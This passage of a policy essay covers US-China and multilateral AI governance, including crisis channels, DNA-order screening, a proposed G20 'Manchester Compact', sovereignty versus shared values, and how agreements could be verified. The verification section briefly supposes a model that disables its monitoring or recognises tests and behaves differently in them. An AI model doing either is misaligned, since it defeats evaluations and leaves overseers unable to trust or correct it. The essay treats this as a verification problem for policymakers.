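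Neither government can assume the other will answer a call in a crisis. When the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two defence ministers and China declined. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the September summit also produced a plan for a memorandum on crisis communication between the two armed forces, which may help.

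Getting governments to report accidents honestly will be harder. A government that reports an accident reveals what its companies' models can do and where their safeguards fail. It may also suspect that the other side will use "accident" as an excuse for a deliberate attack. These problems have little to do with core socialist values or American liberalism. Britain and France would face them too, though they would trust each other more.

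Asia Society argues that the larger obstacle is bureaucratic. In Washington, CAISI has the expertise but no authority, and the security agencies that do have authority know less about how models behave. The Treasury, which leads the talks, has a small staff and little background in AI. In China, several ministries and the armed forces could claim responsibility for the issue, and none is clearly in charge of evaluating the most advanced models. Asia Society expects one or two years of work to produce a set of limited arrangements rather than a single treaty.

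Biological weapons are a promising place to start, because neither government wants a terrorist group to be able to make them. A contributor to ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* suggests that the two countries could agree to screen orders for synthetic DNA. Companies that make DNA to order would compare each requested sequence with those of dangerous organisms before shipping it. This would hinder someone who had obtained instructions from a model, and neither country would have to show the other its models. Nuclear risks are another possible area for agreement. Since April 2024, the US nuclear security agency and national laboratories have secretly tested whether Anthropic's models could help with nuclear and radiological weapons, and Anthropic is sharing the method behind the resulting safeguards with other developers.

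Cyberattacks are the most urgent subject but probably the worst one to start with, because each government spies on the other's networks and would have to discuss abilities it uses itself.

### The Manchester Compact

Britain wants to bring more countries into this kind of agreement. On 30 November 2026 its prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on governments to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. In *We need to draw a line in the sand*, the Prime Minister's Office said that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial uses.

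The G20 is a sensible place to seek agreement, since it includes China, the United States, India, Russia and Saudi Arabia but is far smaller than the UN. Human oversight should be the easiest standard to agree on, because China and the United States both say they want it. A disclosure standard would extend the agreement between Trump and Xi to other countries. Both countries are likely to resist independent checks. The American government keeps its tests of advanced models secret and voluntary, and Chinese companies grade their models' answers to their own question banks before filing.

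Burnham could get every government to sign by leaving the word "independent" undefined, but each would then appoint its own checkers. That would still have some value if the checkers published their results in a common format, because a British minister could at least ask why a model had passed in one country and failed in another.

### Proposals on what AI should value

Governments have also proposed principles that would reach further, into the values AI should serve. The main proposals differ in who wrote them and who would judge whether a country complies:

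| Proposal | Who took part | Values | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global AI Governance Initiative (2023) | China | Xi's six "common values", sovereignty, human control | None |
| Global AI Governance Action Plan (2025) | China, at a conference in Shanghai | Privacy, data security, respect for national conditions | None |
| World AI Cooperation Organization (proposed 2025) | China, which invited others to help design it | Shared benefits and coordinated governance | Undecided |
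| UN scientific panel and global dialogue (2025) | All UN members | Left to governments to discuss | None |
| Council of Europe convention (2024) | 46 members, the EU and 11 other states | Human rights, democracy and the rule of law | Binding on states that ratify it |

Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023. It asks countries to align AI development with his six "common values", so China has in a sense already proposed an international value standard for AI. It also tells AI suppliers to respect other countries' sovereignty, obey their laws and accept their jurisdiction, which leaves each government to interpret the standard.

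The Action Plan of July 2025 has 13 points and is more practical. It proposes shared platforms for safety testing, where countries would recognise each other's results, a system for sharing information about threats, and faster work on standards at ISO, the IEC and the ITU. Concordia AI found no clear mechanism for carrying out the plan, and noted that the conference had issued it, not the central government. At the same event, Premier Li Qiang proposed the new cooperation organisation, tentatively headquartered in Shanghai, but gave few other details.

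China says that the UN should remain the main forum for governing AI. A foreign ministry spokesperson repeated this in September when asked whether talks with Washington were enough to govern AI worldwide, and added that China was willing to keep talking to the United States, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created two bodies, neither of which can set rules. A 40-member scientific panel assesses evidence about non-military AI, as the UN's climate panel does for global warming, and governments discuss policy at an annual dialogue. In September 2025, the White House's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that the United States rejected any attempt by international bodies to take central control of AI.

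The Council of Europe, which is separate from the EU, has the only binding treaty of the group. The United States helped to draft it and signed it in September 2024. States that ratify it must make sure that their authorities' use of AI respects human rights and give people enough information to challenge decisions that seriously affect them. But it does not cover national defence, states can exempt activities that protect national security, and each state may choose how far to apply the treaty's own rules to private companies. Even countries that share a commitment to human rights could agree on a treaty only by leaving out much of what worries people about AI.

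### Does sovereignty rule out common values?

Yaqiu Wang argues that China's proposals weaken rights because they put a state's legal authority ahead of international human rights standards. If every model must obey local law, and no outsider may judge that law, a common standard for political speech can only require models to obey the local authorities, and a chatbot that hides a massacre where the law requires it would meet that standard.

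One of China's demands, that foreign companies follow its laws, is ordinary. The EU demands the same, and few people conclude that it rejects common values. The difference is whether a government accepts any standard above its own law by which others may criticise it. European governments do, since people can take them to the European Court of Human Rights. The United States accepts much less outside judgement, but its own courts can overrule the government.

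Wang's argument is weaker for values other than political speech. China has ratified the UN convention against torture and adopted the UNESCO Recommendation on AI. In March 2024 it co-sponsored an American resolution in the UN General Assembly affirming that human rights need protection throughout the life of an AI system. Four months later the United States co-sponsored a Chinese resolution on helping poorer countries develop AI. A government that believes in sovereignty can evidently still accept common principles, but it does not let others check whether it complies, and it cites sovereignty when they complain. So a common standard on cruelty, fraud or child safety remains possible with China, but one on criticism of the state does not look possible under the Party's present approach.

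Defenders of the Chinese position reply that sovereignty protects countries that had no part in writing the rules, and the facts give them a good case. In *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the UN's advisory body on AI examined seven prominent international AI governance initiatives. Seven countries belonged to all of them, and 118, mostly in the global South, belonged to none. No African country helped to draft the Council of Europe's treaty. When Washington ordered that foreign nationals be barred from Anthropic's Fable 5 model, governments also saw that they could lose access to an American system overnight. Asia Society thinks the order may have pushed some of them towards Chinese open-weight models.

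But giving governments a larger say does not always give one to the people they govern. Wang cites a China Media Project study of a Ugandan chatbot that local developers built on Alibaba's Qwen. The chatbot repeated Beijing's preferred account of China and softened criticism of Uganda's own government. Ugandan officials might be content with that as an exercise of sovereignty. A Ugandan journalist looking for evidence of corruption, whom neither Beijing nor Washington would have consulted, would have gained nothing from it.

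China's stress on sovereignty also has limits when its own interests are involved. In an action plan with China, African countries affirm the one-China principle and firmly support China's "core interests". The plan covers much more than AI, so this support is not a condition for receiving AI tools. Still, it shows that China, like other powers, expects political support from its partners while promising not to interfere in their affairs.

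Countries might more easily agree on a more modest standard that leaves the content of political answers to national law but requires that models not disguise restrictions. Developers would publish the subjects on which law or company policy limits their models, and a model that declined a question because of a rule would say so. Under Trump's order on federal purchases, disclosing a model's instructions is already one way to show neutrality. The Chinese government might still refuse, because a published list of forbidden subjects would show citizens what to look up. The standard would also do little about fluent answers that omit relevant information.

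### How one country could check another

Verification is easiest for technical standards, because an auditor can visit a company and inspect its records. The Chinese proposal for mutually recognised tests would also require both countries to use the same test and keep its questions secret, so that developers could not train for them. They would then have to confirm that the tested model is the one the public gets, for instance by comparing a digital fingerprint of its parameters. It is unclear who would hold the secret questions, since each side would suspect the other of passing them to its own companies.

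The number of tests needed also grows quickly as the permitted failure rate falls. Suppose two countries agree that a model's rate of crossing a red line, such as disabling its monitoring, must be below one in 10,000 tasks. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of no failures in *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When *p* is 1/10,000, this chance falls to 5 percent after about 30,000 tests, so a tester needs that many tests without a failure to be 95 percent confident that the rate is below the limit. A computer can run that many, but the calculation assumes that the test tasks resemble real ones and that the model behaves the same way in both. If a model recognises tests and behaves differently in them, the second assumption is false, and running more tests does not help.

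A limit on training dangerous models would be harder to check. Researchers can use satellite images to find large data centres and roughly estimate their power, as they did with Huawei's site at Horinger, but the images cannot show what the chips are computing. To find that out, inspectors would need access to the buildings or trustworthy records from the chips themselves. Neither American nor Chinese companies would want the other country's inspectors near their most valuable models. Arms control has dealt with similar suspicions, but inspectors could count missiles, while AI models are harder to track because they can be copied onto a hard drive.

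The promise to involve humans in military decisions may be the hardest to verify. The same drone can wait for an officer's approval or attack without it, depending on a software setting that its owner can change in seconds. An inspector who sees the safe setting one day therefore can't know whether it will still be on the next. Such a promise can still influence how armed forces train and what they buy, and a government that has made it publicly may be embarrassed to break it, but it would be unwise to rely on it in a war.

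By comparison, the political values of a released model are simple to check. Anyone can download DeepSeek's weights and ask the model about Tiananmen, and researchers can put the same questions to an American model through its public service. A standard for political values is therefore the most practical to verify, but it is also the one governments are least likely to agree on. The military promise that Washington says it already has is the least practical to verify.
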